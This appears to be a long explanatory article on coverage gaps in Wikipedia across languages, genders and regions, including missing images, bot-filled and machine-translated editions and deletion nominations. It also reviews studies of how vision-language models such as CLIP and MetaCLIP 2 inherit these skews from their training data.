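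The Wikimedia Foundation found that nearly half of English Wikipedia articles lack images, and that in most editions between 40% and 60% of articles have one, Art Africa reports. Short articles lack images most often. A place that few people write about is less likely to have an article, and any article it does have is more likely to be short and therefore to lack a photograph.

### How much do language editions share?

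Hecht and Gergle (2010), in *The Tower of Babel Meets Web 2.0*, showed that the English edition, though by far the largest, lacks much of what the others contain. They took the 25 largest editions as of mid-2009, with 11 million articles, and used the links between editions to group articles about the same subject. If an English article linked to a Spanish one, and the Spanish one to a German one, all three went into one group, even without a direct link from English to German.

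Across 25 language editions of Wikipedia, over 74% of subjects had an article in only one language, and 6,966 subjects (0.12%) had one in all 25. The English edition was three times the size of the German edition but covered only about half of the German edition's subjects. Prinzipalmarkt, the main shopping street of Münster, had an article only in German, while the Lansing Lugnuts, a minor league baseball team, had one only in English.

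Some of the subjects that seemed to be covered in only one language might have had an unlinked article in another. Hecht and Gergle had bilingual people search for such articles, and estimated that between 2% and 8% of links were missing, depending on the language. Even on the least favourable assumptions, 68% of subjects were covered in only one language.

They also measured how much two articles on the same subject have in common. Instead of comparing sentences, they compared the links in each article to other subjects, which don't depend on the language:

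overlap = links in both articles / links in the article with fewer links

Even on subjects that all 25 language editions covered, the links in two editions' articles on the same subject overlapped by an average of 41% over 217,000 comparisons. Overlap is the number of shared links divided by the number in the article with fewer links, so if one article has 100 links, the other has 60, and they share 25, the overlap is 42%. Some differences were in content. The Spanish article on psychology, for example, had a section on Latin America's contribution, which the German one lacked. Others are only in linking, because editors may mention biology in both articles but link to it in only one.

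*The Tower of Babel.jpg* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2018) found that 67.4% of images in the same 25 languages appeared in only one edition, and just 142 images appeared in all 25, even though pictures, unlike text, need no translation and all editions can take them from Commons. The study used data from June 2017 and covered 10.4 million images, after removing icons, flags and other pictures that templates repeat across many pages. Similarly, only about 27% of images in the later WIT dataset have text in more than one language.

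He and colleagues compared articles on the same subject in two languages and calculated the share of one article's pictures that also appear in the other. If a French article has two pictures, an English one has three, and they share one, the result is 50% for the French article and 33% for the English one. The averages for language pairs ranged from 22% (German pictures that the Indonesian article also used) to 75.6% (Hungarian pictures that the Romanian article also used). Articles had only about one picture on average, so many individual results must be either 0% or 100%.

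When He and colleagues compared these results with the same measure for links, text varied more than pictures in only 22 of 600 comparisons. Cropping alone doesn't explain the difference, because only five of 100 sampled article pairs used variants of the same image. Some editors may not find each other's pictures. About a third of the file names in another sample were not in English, which makes the files harder to search for.

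On average, the English article contained between 44% (compared with the Slovak edition) and 69% (compared with the Indonesian edition) of the pictures in the other edition's article on the same subject. A dataset built only from the English edition misses about a third or more of the other edition's pictures on subjects that both illustrate, as well as every subject without an English article. Collecting from all editions avoids much of this loss. In the French and English example above, the two articles together contain four different pictures.

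### One subject in many editions

The lead image, at the top of an article, shows what a language edition's editors consider typical or informative. OE Global's *Monday Connect* shows the lead images for "learning" from 40 language editions. Some show children in school, while others show books or brains. None is wrong, but a model that learned the word from only one of them might associate learning with classrooms or anatomy.

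The other pictures in an article also differ between language editions. He et al. found a picture of a Russian Orthodox priest in the Russian article on happiness and one of a gorilla in the German article. Only the Indonesian article on rice had a photograph of a woman pounding rice near Bandung, and only the Catalan article on chocolate showed a Catalan brand.

Such differences often reflect what readers know, so not all of them are errors. The founder of the Wikipedia Diversity Observatory, which studies cultural coverage, told The Signpost (2020) that each edition has a "linguistic point of view", and that the Catalan and Spanish editions treat politics and culture very differently. Hecht and Gergle make a similar point about filling gaps by translation. Danish readers probably don't need a section on Latin America in their psychology article, and adding it would make the Danish edition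 less useful.

But an edition doesn't always concentrate on the places where people speak its language. Graham found 433 geotagged articles about Egypt in the Arabic edition in 2014, compared with 2,428 about Italy. The English edition had more articles than the Arabic one about almost every Arabic-speaking country in the Middle East. A photograph of an Egyptian monument was therefore more likely to have an English caption than an Arabic one.

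### Editions that bots filled

Lsjbot, a program by the linguist Sverker Johansson, generated most of the Cebuano edition and made it the second-largest by number of articles. According to Pew Research Center's *Wikipedia at 25*, the edition grew from 1.2 million articles in 2015 to 6.1 million in 2025, although it has few active users. Hindi is the third most spoken language in the world, but its edition ranks only 25th in page views.

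Tatariya, Kulmizev and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is Your Wikipedia?*, measured how much of each edition is repetition. They took every edition except English and applied filters that dataset builders normally use on messy web text. The filters removed characters from the wrong script, then articles with identical text, and then articles that were nearly identical. For the last step, they estimated the similarity of two articles A and B as

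J(A, B) = pieces of text in both / pieces of text in either

and removed articles that scored above 0.85. Two articles that have 95 pieces in common, and five each of their own, score 95/105, or 0.90, so they count as near-duplicates. This is typical of bot articles, where only a place name and a population figure change.

| Edition | Articles before filtering | Share that near-duplicate filtering removed |
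|---|---|---|
| Cebuano | 6.1 million | 80% |
| Vietnamese | 1.3 million | 58% |
| Swedish | 2.6 million | 47% |
| Dutch | 2.1 million | 35% |

Overall, the filters removed 29% of articles but only 12% of the text, because the repetitive articles are short. The filter for identical text removed almost 60% of the articles in the Yorùbá edition. Many of the removed articles contained only the heading "Reference".

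A repetitive article may still be useful. A two-sentence stub about a Philippine region may be accurate, and if it has a photograph, it can supply an image with a place name. But a model would learn almost nothing new about the language from it.

Quality also tends to vary within small editions. *Utilizing citation index and synthetic quality measure to compare Wikipedia languages* (2025) scored the quality of each edition's most cited articles. In the Azerbaijani, Belarusian and Lithuanian editions, the average score fell for most topics when the sample grew from the most prominent articles to the top 100. Checking only a few famous subjects would therefore overstate the quality of these editions.

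### Machine translation and the next translation system

Uncorrected machine translation may do more harm than repetitive templates, because it looks like ordinary writing. According to Tarkowski and Valdelli, editors of four African-language Wikipedias estimated that 40 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. The editors did not count the articles, but they are among the few people who can judge the text. In September 2025, administrators closed the Greenlandic edition, arguing that AI-generated content was harming the language.

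Translation errors in small languages may compound. A translation system for a small language has little text to learn from, so it makes many mistakes. Someone who doesn't speak the language might use it to add hundreds of articles to Wikipedia. Because Wikipedia is often the only large, well-organised source of text in that language, developers use it to train the next system, which learns the mistakes as correct usage. The same number of bad articles would hardly matter for a language with millions of other pages online.

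Tatariya and colleagues provide some support for part of this chain. Language models trained on their filtered editions mostly did as well as or better than models trained on the unfiltered ones, with the largest gains for the lower-quality editions. Bad text in Wikipedia can therefore make a model worse. However, their filters mainly catch repetition and wrong scripts. A fluent but wrong translation passes if it uses the right alphabet and differs from other articles, so the experiment doesn't show how much machine translation harms models.

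Machine translation can also distort the tests used to measure it. *Flores*, a common test for translation systems, uses sentences from Wikipedia that people have translated into many languages. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (2025) reports an experiment in which most systems scored higher, and their ranking sometimes changed, when translations from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini replaced the human ones. A system can therefore appear to improve because its output resembles machine-translated text in the reference answers. The experiment added the machine translations on purpose, so it doesn't show how common such contamination is in practice.

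Poor Wikipedia text can also affect image datasets whose captions come from elsewhere. Tatariya and colleagues note that a widely used program that sorts web pages by language was trained on Wikipedia. If much of an edition is English text or garbled translation, such a program may mislabel real captions in that edition's language. Mistranslated words that no speaker uses could also end up in MetaCLIP 2's concept lists.

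### Where Wikipedia does better

Many small editions are in good condition. Tatariya and colleagues sorted editions into four tiers by how much text survived the filters, and 113 editions in the languages with the fewest digital resources reached the top tier. They take this as a sign of dedicated moderators. The result is good evidence that small editions aren't mostly junk, but it doesn't prove that their text is correct, because the filters miss many bad translations.

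Wikipedia also covers more languages than many systems from large companies. Facebook's NLLB translation model handles about 200, and Google's mT5 handles 101. For languages such as Cree and Cherokee, Wikipedia is one of the few public collections of text. But over 6,000 of the world's more than 7,000 living languages lack support across mainstream devices and software, according to Stanford HAI's *How Can AI Support Language Digitization and Digital Inclusion?*. People who can't easily type their language on a phone will struggle to write Wikipedia articles in it.

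Volunteers have organised campaigns to add what is missing. Wiki Loves Africa, a photo contest that started in 2014, asks for pictures on a different theme each year. The first theme was food, which produces pictures of everyday life that a list of famous buildings wouldn't. Wiki Unseen, a Wikimedia Foundation campaign, adds images to biographies of Black and Indigenous people and other people of colour. Emigrants help too, and the Oxford Internet Institute credits people of Indian and Chinese origin abroad with adding much about their home countries.

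Graham and Dittus wrote in 2018 that such efforts were helping to close the gap, but they gave no before-and-after count. The effect on a training set also depends on whether editors use the uploaded photographs in articles. If a contest brings 10,000 photographs to Commons and editors place 500 of them in articles, a dataset built like WIT gets only those 500. Adding the contest's best pictures to articles, with captions in the local languages, could therefore do as much for such a dataset as running another contest.

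## Who is missing, and how are men and women pictured?

About one in five of Wikipedia's biographies is about a woman. *Ms. Categorized* (Tripodi, 2021) reports that the share in the English edition rose from 16.8% in January 2017 to 18.3% in February 2020. *Survival of the Notable* (Huq and Ciampaglia, 2024) reports 390,962 women among 1.98 million people in November 2023, or 19.8%, though this count includes some people whose articles editors had deleted. If the share has kept growing by a little over 0.4 percentage points a year, it is now about 21%.

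The share of Wikipedia biographies that are about women varies widely by period. Huq and Ciampaglia cite research that found that women are the subjects of only 5 to 10% of biographies of people born in the 17th and 18th centuries, and roughly 25% of biographies of living people. A program that extracts one portrait from each biography would collect about four portraits of men for every portrait of a woman overall, and the share of women would be far lower among historical figures.

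### Ten language editions compared

The most detailed comparison of text and pictures is by Beytía, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Visual Gender Biases in Wikipedia* (2022). They started with all 6.22 million people on Wikidata in February 2020, then collected the articles about them in the ten most widely spoken languages. They left out image files in the SVG, PNG and GIF formats, which are mostly icons. For each edition, they divided the women's figure by the men's on four measures:

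| Measure | Text | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | Number of biographies | Number of biographies with pictures |
| Amount | Average length | Average number of images |
| Quality | Average article score | Average image score |
| Spread | Average number of language editions with an article | The same, for illustrated articles |

A ratio of 1 means equality, and a lower ratio means men have more. The largest gap by far was in selection, where women had between 14.7% (Russian) and 22.5% (Hindi) of the biographies, or ratios of about 0.17 and 0.29. The ratios for illustrated biographies were almost the same, so editors seem about as likely to illustrate a woman's biography as a man's.

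After selection, most differences were small, and many favoured women. Women's biographies were longer in seven of the ten editions and had higher quality scores in all of them. Their images scored about as well as men's or slightly better. There was no consistent gap in the number of languages a biography appeared in. Women were ahead in the Russian and Arabic editions, and men were ahead in the Chinese, Indonesian and Spanish ones.

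The number of images was the main exception. Men's biographies had more on average in the English, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Chinese and Bengali editions, while women's had more in the Indonesian one. In English, the difference was tiny for most biographies. For any number of images, the shares of men's and women's biographies with that many or fewer differ by at most 1.5 percentage points. This difference is statistically significant only because there are so many biographies, although a few men with very many images could still raise the men's average.

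The image scores come from a program that Beytía and colleagues trained to distinguish 150,000 pictures that Commons volunteers had marked as high quality from 150,000 random ones. It was right 85% of the time. The scores roughly separate good photographs from poor ones, but they don't indicate whether a surgeon is pictured in an operating theatre or at a party.

Biographies with no picture may matter more to dataset builders than these differences. In the English edition, 658,000 biographies (39%) had images and 1.02 million had none. The illustrated share was 34% in Chinese, 71% in French and 80% in Portuguese. Software may explain part of this contrast, because some editions automatically fill an article's infobox with a picture from Wikidata.

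Adding a photograph to each of the 1.02 million English Wikipedia biographies that lack one would more than double the number of illustrated biographies, but it would hardly change their ratio of men to women, because most of the people without pictures are also men. Changing the ratio would require more articles about women.

### Inventors and their machines

Only 14.5% of the English biographies in science and technology were about women. These biographies had text of about the same length and quality as men's, but fewer images. Beytía and colleagues investigated why by looking for the best-illustrated people in a random sample of 50,000 biographies.

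Many of the best-illustrated people were men who had made things. Zhang Heng, who invented a seismograph, had 23 images, Alan Turing had 15, and René Laennec, who invented the stethoscope, had 13. The best-illustrated woman, the computer scientist Grace Hopper, had 10, including symbols of the ranks she held in the US Navy. A plausible explanation, though one based on hand-picked examples, is that inventions leave behind objects, plans and sketches that editors can show, while a career of promotions and awards mostly leaves portraits.

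Many of the extra images in men's biographies may not show men. For example, an extraction program would store a photograph of a wooden stethoscope under the name of its inventor, Laennec. If such images are common, the image count overstates the difference in the number of faces, but the training data would pair inventions with men's names more often than with women's.

Differences between men's and women's images within an occupation can also have ordinary causes. In sports biographies on English Wikipedia, women had more and better images than men. Beytía and colleagues suggest that this may depend on which sports women play. Badminton players, for example, have very good pictures and are more often women than men.

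### How the baseline changes the verdict

A fifth is far below women's share of the population, but Wikipedia follows published sources, which have long paid more attention to men. In *It's a Man's Wikipedia?* (2015), Wagner, Garcia and colleagues therefore compared six language editions with three lists of notable people, checking what proportion of the women and of the men listed had an article.

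| List | People with articles | Women | Median words, women | Median words, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freebase, an open database | 109,481 | 11.6% | 458 | 412 |
| Pantheon, a database of famous people | 11,341 | 13.2% | 1,106 | 1,017 |
| *Human Accomplishment*, a book on arts and sciences before 1950 | 4,002 | 2.2% | 1,121 | 820 |

Most editions covered a slightly higher proportion of the women than of the men, but the differences were not statistically significant. Wagner and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia covers notable men and women equally well.

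The conclusion depends on the quality of the lists, and two of them rely partly on Wikipedia. Pantheon includes only people with a presence in more than 25 language editions, so people must already be well covered to be listed. Freebase took some of its data from Wikipedia. *Human Accomplishment* drew on encyclopedias and other reference works, but it names only 88 women.

Checking Wikipedia against a reference book can hide a gender gap if the book leaves out a larger share of women than men. Suppose 1,000 men and 200 women in some field deserve an article, and the book lists 900 of the men and 100 of the women. Wikipedia has articles on 810 of the listed men and 95 of the listed women, and on nobody else. It then covers 90% of the men and 95% of the women in the book, but 81% of the men and under 48% of the women who deserve an article.

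Wagner and colleagues tried to address this problem by using three lists with little overlap, in the hope that the lists wouldn't all have the same bias. But all three may favour men, because they depend on records from societies that gave women fewer chances to become known. The study is reasonable evidence that Wikipedia didn't add much to the inequality in these lists, but weak evidence that it covers women fairly.

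A later study (2016) by some of the same researchers examined whether women had to be more notable than men to get an article. Women with articles were on average slightly more notable than the men, judging by the number of language editions and Google results, as one would expect if only very prominent women got articles. But in Chinese, Indonesian and Spanish, Beytía and colleagues found that the men had articles in more languages than the women.

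Averages are also a poor test of whether editors hold women to a higher standard. If editors applied the same standard to everyone, but the men included thousands of minor footballers known in only one country, the men's average would still be lower. A better test would compare men and women who only just qualified for an article, or only just failed to.

Wagner and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles about women mention romantic relationships and family much more often than articles about men do. Datasets that keep the whole article with its pictures, such as WikiWeb2M, therefore include this difference.

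### Do editors nominate women's biographies for deletion more often?

When an editor doubts that a subject meets the notability test, they can nominate the article for deletion. Volunteers discuss it for about a week, and then an administrator keeps the article, deletes it, merges it into another or replaces it with a link to another. Researchers disagree about whether articles about women fare worse in this process.

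Adams and colleagues (2019) analysed about 6,300 deletion discussions and found that articles about women academics were no more likely to be deleted, according to Tripodi. Huq and Ciampaglia report that Worku and colleagues (2020) found no systematic bias in deletion decisions against articles on topics that interest women or men.

Tripodi argues that such studies miss an earlier step, the nomination for deletion. She collected 22,174 biographies that editors of the English edition had nominated between January 2017 and February 2020. Biographies of women made up 17 to 18% of all biographies at the time, but consistently more than 25% of those nominated. Editors then kept about 25% of the nominated women's biographies and 17% of the men's, which suggests that nominations of women were more often mistaken.

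These figures imply that a woman's biography was about 1.5 times as likely as a man's to be nominated. Once nominated, 75% of women's biographies were not kept, compared with 83% of men's. This offsets only part of the difference, so women's biographies were still about 1.4 times as likely to disappear as separate articles (1.5 × 75/83).

However, Tripodi compared the nominations for deletion with all biographies, old and new. New articles tend to be short and attract more nominations, and campaigns such as Women in Red had recently added many biographies of women. Suppose women made up 25% of new biographies and editors nominated only new ones, without regard to gender. Women would then make up 25% of nominations even if they were only 18% of all biographies.

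Huq and Ciampaglia dealt with this by taking the age of each article into account. They used survival analysis, a method from medicine that estimates how long patients live after treatment. Here, an article "survives" until an editor nominates it. The estimated share still without a nomination at time t is

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × …

where the product runs over all the times up to t at which nominations occurred, d is the number of articles nominated at each of those times, and n is the number still at risk just before it. If editors nominate 20 of 1,000 articles in the first month and 10 of the remaining 980 in the second, S is 0.98 × 0.99, or about 0.97. Calculating this separately for men and women compares articles of the same age.

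An analysis of English Wikipedia's history up to November 2023 covered 84,366 biographies nominated for deletion. Editors nominated women's biographies sooner than men's but took longer to agree on deleting them, even after allowing for the size of the discussion. They also merged or redirected women's biographies into men's more often than the reverse. If an editor moves a woman's photograph to her husband's article after a merger, an extraction program will store it under his name.

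This is better evidence than a comparison of totals, and it favours Tripodi's view of nominations. It doesn't contradict the finding on academics, because decisions about nominated articles can be even-handed when the nominations are not. It also doesn't prove that nominators react to gender, because beginners at training events write many of the new biographies of women, and their articles may look less finished.

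Some individual cases are hard to explain that way. Lois K. Alexander Lane founded two museums devoted to Black fashion. An editor removed a new biography of her from the main encyclopedia for lack of notability, although Tripodi found that it already linked to seven credible independent sources, including the Washington Post and the Smithsonian.

Deletion discussions can directly explain only a small part of the gap. Editors nominated about 4% of the biographies in Huq and Ciampaglia's data for deletion, while men outnumbered women by 1.19 million. The nominations don't include faster deletions or rejected drafts. The physicist Donna Strickland had no article when she won a Nobel Prize in 2018 because editors had not considered her notable enough. The two men who shared the prize with her had been in Wikipedia since 2005. Defending articles against deletion also takes time that volunteers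 could spend writing new ones.

### Pictures of occupations and social roles

A model may learn what a nurse or an engineer looks like from Wikipedia's articles about those jobs. Zagovora, Flöck and Wagner (2017) examined such articles in the German edition. Beytía and colleagues report that 44.8% of the images showed men doing the job and 12.4% showed women, so men made up 78% of the images that showed either.

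The choice of picture is especially visible in German, because most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. When readers look up "Journalistin" (a female journalist), Wikipedia redirects them to the article under the masculine form. The title of the 2017 study quotes the notice they see.

A smaller study from 2020 compared English Wikipedia's pictures of librarians, nurses, computer programmers and civil engineers with US employment figures. Men were overrepresented in all four occupations, including the two held mostly by women. Four occupations are too few to generalise from, and US figures are a questionable baseline for an encyclopedia with readers worldwide. Another study found no gender difference in the number of images in the biographies of chief executives of 1,000 large US companies.

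In *Online images amplify gender bias*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024) covered far more roles. Their main results, including the comparison with the US census and an experiment on people's beliefs, concern Google's image search and don't apply to Wikipedia. They used Wikipedia material only to repeat the analysis of images and text.

For that part they used WIT, so the results describe data that developers use for training. They took social categories from WordNet, such as "physician" or "neighbour", and found images for 1,523 of them in WIT's English articles. A program cut out the faces, three paid raters in the United States labelled each one as male, female or non-binary, and they used the label that most raters chose.

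*Images on Wikipedia "amplify gender bias"*, a review by Bri and Bayer in The Signpost, the newspaper of Wikipedia's volunteers, quotes the Wikipedia results from the paper's supplement. Across 1,244 categories, 68% of the faces were male. In a narrower analysis of 495 categories, 80% of the categories had more male than female faces. A category with 55 male and 45 female faces counts towards that 80%, so the figure doesn't mean that 80% of the faces were male. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, quotes Guilbeault as saying that over 70% of Wikipedia's images show males, a figure that may come from a different way of counting.

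Guilbeault and colleagues also concluded that Wikipedia's images are more skewed than its text. Bri and Bayer found this comparison seriously flawed because the language model used to represent Wikipedia's text was trained on a mixture of Wikipedia and Gigaword, a collection of news reports. About 4.3 billion of the 5.6 billion words and word parts in that mixture came from Gigaword, so the comparison is mostly between Wikipedia's images and old news reports. The count of faces still stands because it doesn't depend on the text model.

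The 68% also needs to be compared with a baseline, because some of the categories are roles that men held almost exclusively for centuries, and many free pictures are old. A reader argues this in a comment below the review, and it probably explains part of the skew. The skew can still do harm in training, because a model trained on mostly male physicians in WIT can't learn that many of the pictures are from the 19th century unless the captions give the dates.

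### Women look younger

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) added age to the analysis in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*. Two of their many datasets contain Wikipedia images.

One dataset is again WIT, with 14,709 faces from 1,251 categories. Raters put each face into one of seven age groups, from 0–11 to 75 and over. Women were rated on average 0.71 groups younger than men, compared with 0.37 in ordinary Google searches. The groups have different widths (18–24 covers seven years and 35–54 covers twenty), so 0.71 groups can't be converted into a fixed number of years. The two figures also cover different sets of categories, so they don't prove that Wikipedia is worse than Google.

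The ages in WIT are guesses from faces, so make-up or retouching could make women seem younger than they are. The second dataset, IMDb–Wiki, avoids this problem because it has the celebrities' birth dates and the dates of the photographs. Women were on average 3.27 years younger than men in its roughly 58,000 images from Wikipedia, and 6.5 years younger in its images from IMDb, the film database.

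This confirms a real age difference among these celebrities, but they come from the 100,000 most visited IMDb pages, so most are probably actors and other entertainers. The difference may not hold for scientists or politicians. Actresses may also get fewer parts, and so fewer photographs, as they age.

Guilbeault and colleagues argue that online images distort reality, since men and women in the US workforce don't differ systematically in age. They tested this directly only with Google's images. On Wikipedia, part of the age gap could arise because women make up a larger share of biographies of recent people. If the men in a dataset include many elderly 19th-century statesmen and the women include relatively many young athletes from the last decade, the women will be younger on average even if each portrait is typical of the person's career.

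### Non-binary people

These studies contain little information about non-binary people because the researchers left them out of the main comparisons. Beytía and colleagues found only 1,223 people on Wikidata, or 0.02%, with a gender other than male or female, a group in which they included transgender men and women. That was too few to compare by language and occupation. Huq and Ciampaglia excluded the 0.09% of people in their data with non-binary labels for a similar reason.

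The count of 1,223 is uncertain because Wikidata had no gender for nearly 10% of people, or about 600,000. If 0.2% of them belonged to the same group, the true number would be about double. Some people also never state their gender publicly, or do so only after an editor has filled in the field.

Labelling faces doesn't solve this. In both papers by Guilbeault and colleagues, raters chose "non-binary" in about 2% of judgements, and the researchers excluded those answers. The answers recorded how a stranger perceived a face, which can differ from how the person identifies.

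Tripodi gives examples rather than rates. In 2018, editors nominated the biographies of the transgender actress Dominique Jackson, the transgender activist Akkai Padmashali and the non-binary artist kimura byol-nathalie lemoine for deletion. All three articles survived. These cases show that such nominations happen, but not whether they happen more often than for other people with similar source coverage.

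### Race, nationality and disability

The clearest evidence on race comes from *"Too Soon" to Count?*, in which Lemieux, Zhang and Tripodi examined biographies of academics that editors had nominated for deletion. For white men, a strong online presence in reputable, independent sources predicted that the article would stay. But women and people of colour were more likely to lose their articles even with an equal or greater online presence.

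Online presence is an imperfect substitute for notability because many search results are not reliable sources. But if it is equally imperfect for everyone, it should predict the outcome about equally well for each group. Tripodi also noticed signs of antisemitism and repeated nominations of Black footballers from Gambia who had extensive coverage in international newspapers, though she describes both observations as preliminary.

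Nationality is easier to count than race, but it is a poor substitute. Bri and Bayer's review cites a 2023 study that found 290,750 German citizens on Wikidata and 4,744 Vietnamese citizens, a ratio of 61 to 1, although the two countries have populations of similar size. These counts don't show how Wikipedia treats Germans of Vietnamese descent, who would count as German.

Missing labels limit what anyone can conclude, as with the rural birthplaces in Kronk's study. In Beytía and colleagues' data, 20% of people were recorded as women and 10% had no recorded gender, so the true share of women was between 20% and 30%. Nearly 20% had a recorded birthplace in Europe, but 65% had no recorded birthplace, so the true European share could be anywhere from about 20% to 85%.

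The data on disability are worse, because none of the studies described here recorded it. Photographs can't supply the missing data, since many disabilities are invisible, and a missing entry on Wikidata doesn't mean that a person has no disability. A useful count would also have to separate portraits in biographies from illustrations in medical articles, because a dataset could have many pictures of wheelchair users and still show few of them as teachers, politicians or parents.

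## Do models inherit the gaps?

Vision-language models reproduce skews in their training data. The clearest evidence is about gender in web images, and researchers have hardly tested how much Wikipedia contributes.

When a training set has few pictures of a subject, a model can learn too little about it and then make mistakes or give a more familiar answer instead. The MetaCLIP results on birds and flowers support the link between scarce data and weak learning, because a model trained with more weight on rare concepts recognised them better. *Rewriting History* (2025) tested the same link in language models by adding or removing training documents about particular facts. Adding documents generally helped a model learn a fact and removing them hindered it, though not in every case.

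Stereotypes can also arise when examples are plentiful. If a dataset has a million pictures of nurses and 90% of them show women, a model may associate the word "nurse" with women, and another million pictures in the same proportions wouldn't change that.

Larger models don't reliably solve the problem. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 models for a related failure, classifying an object by its surroundings. One of their tests pastes city and country cars onto city or country backgrounds, next to objects such as a traffic light or a cow. They scored each model on the combination where it performed worst. This score had a correlation of only 0.05 with model size, compared with 0.41 with training set size.

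### Gender in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a training set with models trained on it. LAION-400M is an open collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web. The team used programs to find people in the pictures and label their perceived gender and ethnicity. Of the about 200 million people who appeared large enough to label, 42% were labelled as men and 35% as women, and the rest had no clear label.

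Among pictures whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, the share of men was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share of people perceived as Black was 51% higher, and the share perceived as Middle Eastern was about three times as high. Such a caption may describe a victim, a police officer or a film, but it still pairs the face with a crime-related word in the model's training data.

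To measure how gender skews carry over, the team took 2,261 social categories, such as "sailor", from the list that Guilbeault and colleagues had used. For each category, they found the captions containing the word, kept those whose pictures showed only men or only women, and calculated the share with women. They then measured which gender CLIP associated with the word:

d = (average similarity to pictures of women − average similarity to pictures of men) / standard deviation of the similarities

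If "sailor" has an average similarity of 0.20 with pictures of women and 0.22 with pictures of men, and the standard deviation is 0.02, d is −1, so the model associates the word more with men.

A straight-line fit of d against the share of women in the data explained 57% to 71% of the variation between categories, depending on which pictures of men and women Girrbach and colleagues used. They also generated pictures for each category with two versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion and counted the women. For these pictures, the fit explained 63% and 64% of the variation. They summarise these results as explaining 60 to 70% of gender bias.

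The 60 to 70% figure describes how well the data predict which categories lean more towards men or women, not how much of the bias would disappear if the data were balanced. If the data show 60%, 70% and 80% men in three occupations, and a generator produces 70%, 85% and 100%, a straight line explains all of the variation even though the generator exaggerates the skew in every occupation.

The study also didn't retrain a model on changed data, and its results on ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the social categories appeared with people who weren't white. *FairDeDup* (Slyman, 2024) compares models trained on all of LAION-400M with models trained on a version without near-duplicates. Removing the duplicates strengthened some biases and weakened others, so changing the data changes the bias, but the direction is hard to predict.

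### CLIP and OpenCLIP

OpenCLIP is an open version of CLIP, and several of its models were trained on LAION's data. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) uses CLIP and OpenCLIP models to compare the effects of model size, data size and data source. It tests how often the models match people in photographs with words about crime, coldness or weakness. The photographs come from FairFace, which consists of cropped faces, and PATA, which shows people in scenes such as offices.

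Their measure, skew, is the relative gap between two groups. If a model matches 12% of one group and 8% of another with words about crime, the skew is 0.5, because 12 is 50% more than 8. The table gives the average gender skew over the three kinds of word, calculated from their results.

| Training data | Small model, FairFace | Small model, PATA | Large model, FairFace | Large model, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
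| OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| LAION, 400 million pairs | 0.32 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.14 |
| LAION, 2 billion pairs | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.21 | 0.57 |

The larger model had less gender skew than the smaller one when trained on OpenAI's data, but more when trained on 400 million LAION pairs. Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that more LAION data increases bias, but in their results average bias rises on FairFace and falls on PATA.

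The data source made the largest difference. Large models trained on LAION's 400 million pairs had about six to eight times as much gender skew as those trained on OpenAI's 400 million. The abstract says LAION improves gender fairness, but the paper's scores and detailed discussion contradict this. For race, average skew was lower with LAION in three of the four comparisons.

A model can also have a low skew and still match many portraits with negative words. The small CLIP model matched 62% of the FairFace portraits with a negative word about warmth, compared with 16% for the small OpenCLIP model trained on 400 million pairs.

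Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues also found that training data predict bias, across 131 CLIP models and 26 datasets, in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. But neither study isolates Wikipedia's effect. OpenAI used the concept list, while LAION used CLIP as a filter. The two datasets may also cover different websites, so the list is only one possible reason for the difference in gender skew.

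### What worldwide data changed

MetaCLIP 2 comes closer, because Chuang and colleagues replaced one English concept list with lists from 329 language editions. They tested the resulting models on three collections of pictures from around the world. Dollar Street shows household objects in homes with very different incomes, GeoDE shows common objects from several world regions, and GLDv2 shows landmarks. The table gives the percentage of pictures that models of the same size classified correctly.

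| Training data | Pairs seen in training | Dollar Street | GeoDE | GLDv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 13 billion | 37.2 | 93.4 | 52.8 |
| Worldwide | 13 billion | 37.2 | 94.3 | 65.8 |
| Non-English | 17 billion | 35.7 | 91.7 | 68.6 |
| Worldwide | 29 billion | 37.9 | 93.4 | 69.0 |

With equal training length, worldwide data raised landmark recognition by 13 percentage points but left the average score on Dollar Street unchanged. Local people often name landmarks in captions, but few people post photos of household items such as toothbrushes with useful captions in any language. The Dollar Street average could also hide gains for some households and losses for others.

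The pictures and the language of the captions changed along with the concept list, so the gain on landmarks doesn't show that better Wikipedia coverage helps. The model trained without English did even better on landmarks than the worldwide model that was trained for as long as the English one. This suggests that the non-English pairs produced the gain, but those pairs had also been selected using the new lists.

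Chuang and colleagues separated the two changes in one small experiment by applying the English list to captions in all languages. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67.5% to 66.9%, but they didn't report that model's results on the three worldwide collections. GLDv2 takes its landmarks from Wikimedia Commons, so a concept list from Wikipedia is likely to suit it particularly well.

### Which country is this?

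Country recognition tests show which answers models give when they are uncertain. *Uncovering Cultural Representation Disparities in Vision-Language Models* (Kadiyala, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used 100 photographs from each of 211 countries and territories. Models including Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini had to name the country, first without options and then with five to choose from. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, for some of the regions.

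| Region | No options | Five options, wrong ones chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| South Asia | 49.1 | 85.5 |
| East Asia | 43.6 | 83.8 |
| North America | 41.9 | 80.2 |
| Western Europe | 30.9 | 77.5 |
| Central Africa | 11.8 | 68.2 |
| Central America | 11.1 | 68.0 |

All the models named the United States, India and Brazil too often. This inflates the scores for those countries, because a model that defaults to "India" will be right about many Indian photographs. It also lowers the scores for other places, because the models misidentified many pictures from Africa and rural South America as India.

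These results only partly match Wikipedia's geography. Central Africa has sparse coverage, and the models recognised it poorly. But they recognised South Asia better than Western Europe, even though Wikipedia covers Europe much more densely. Kadiyala and colleagues suggest that the countries the models recognised best are overrepresented in the training data or look more distinctive. Western European countries may also be hard to tell apart, although South Asia still scored higher when the answer options were random and rarely included a neighbouring country.

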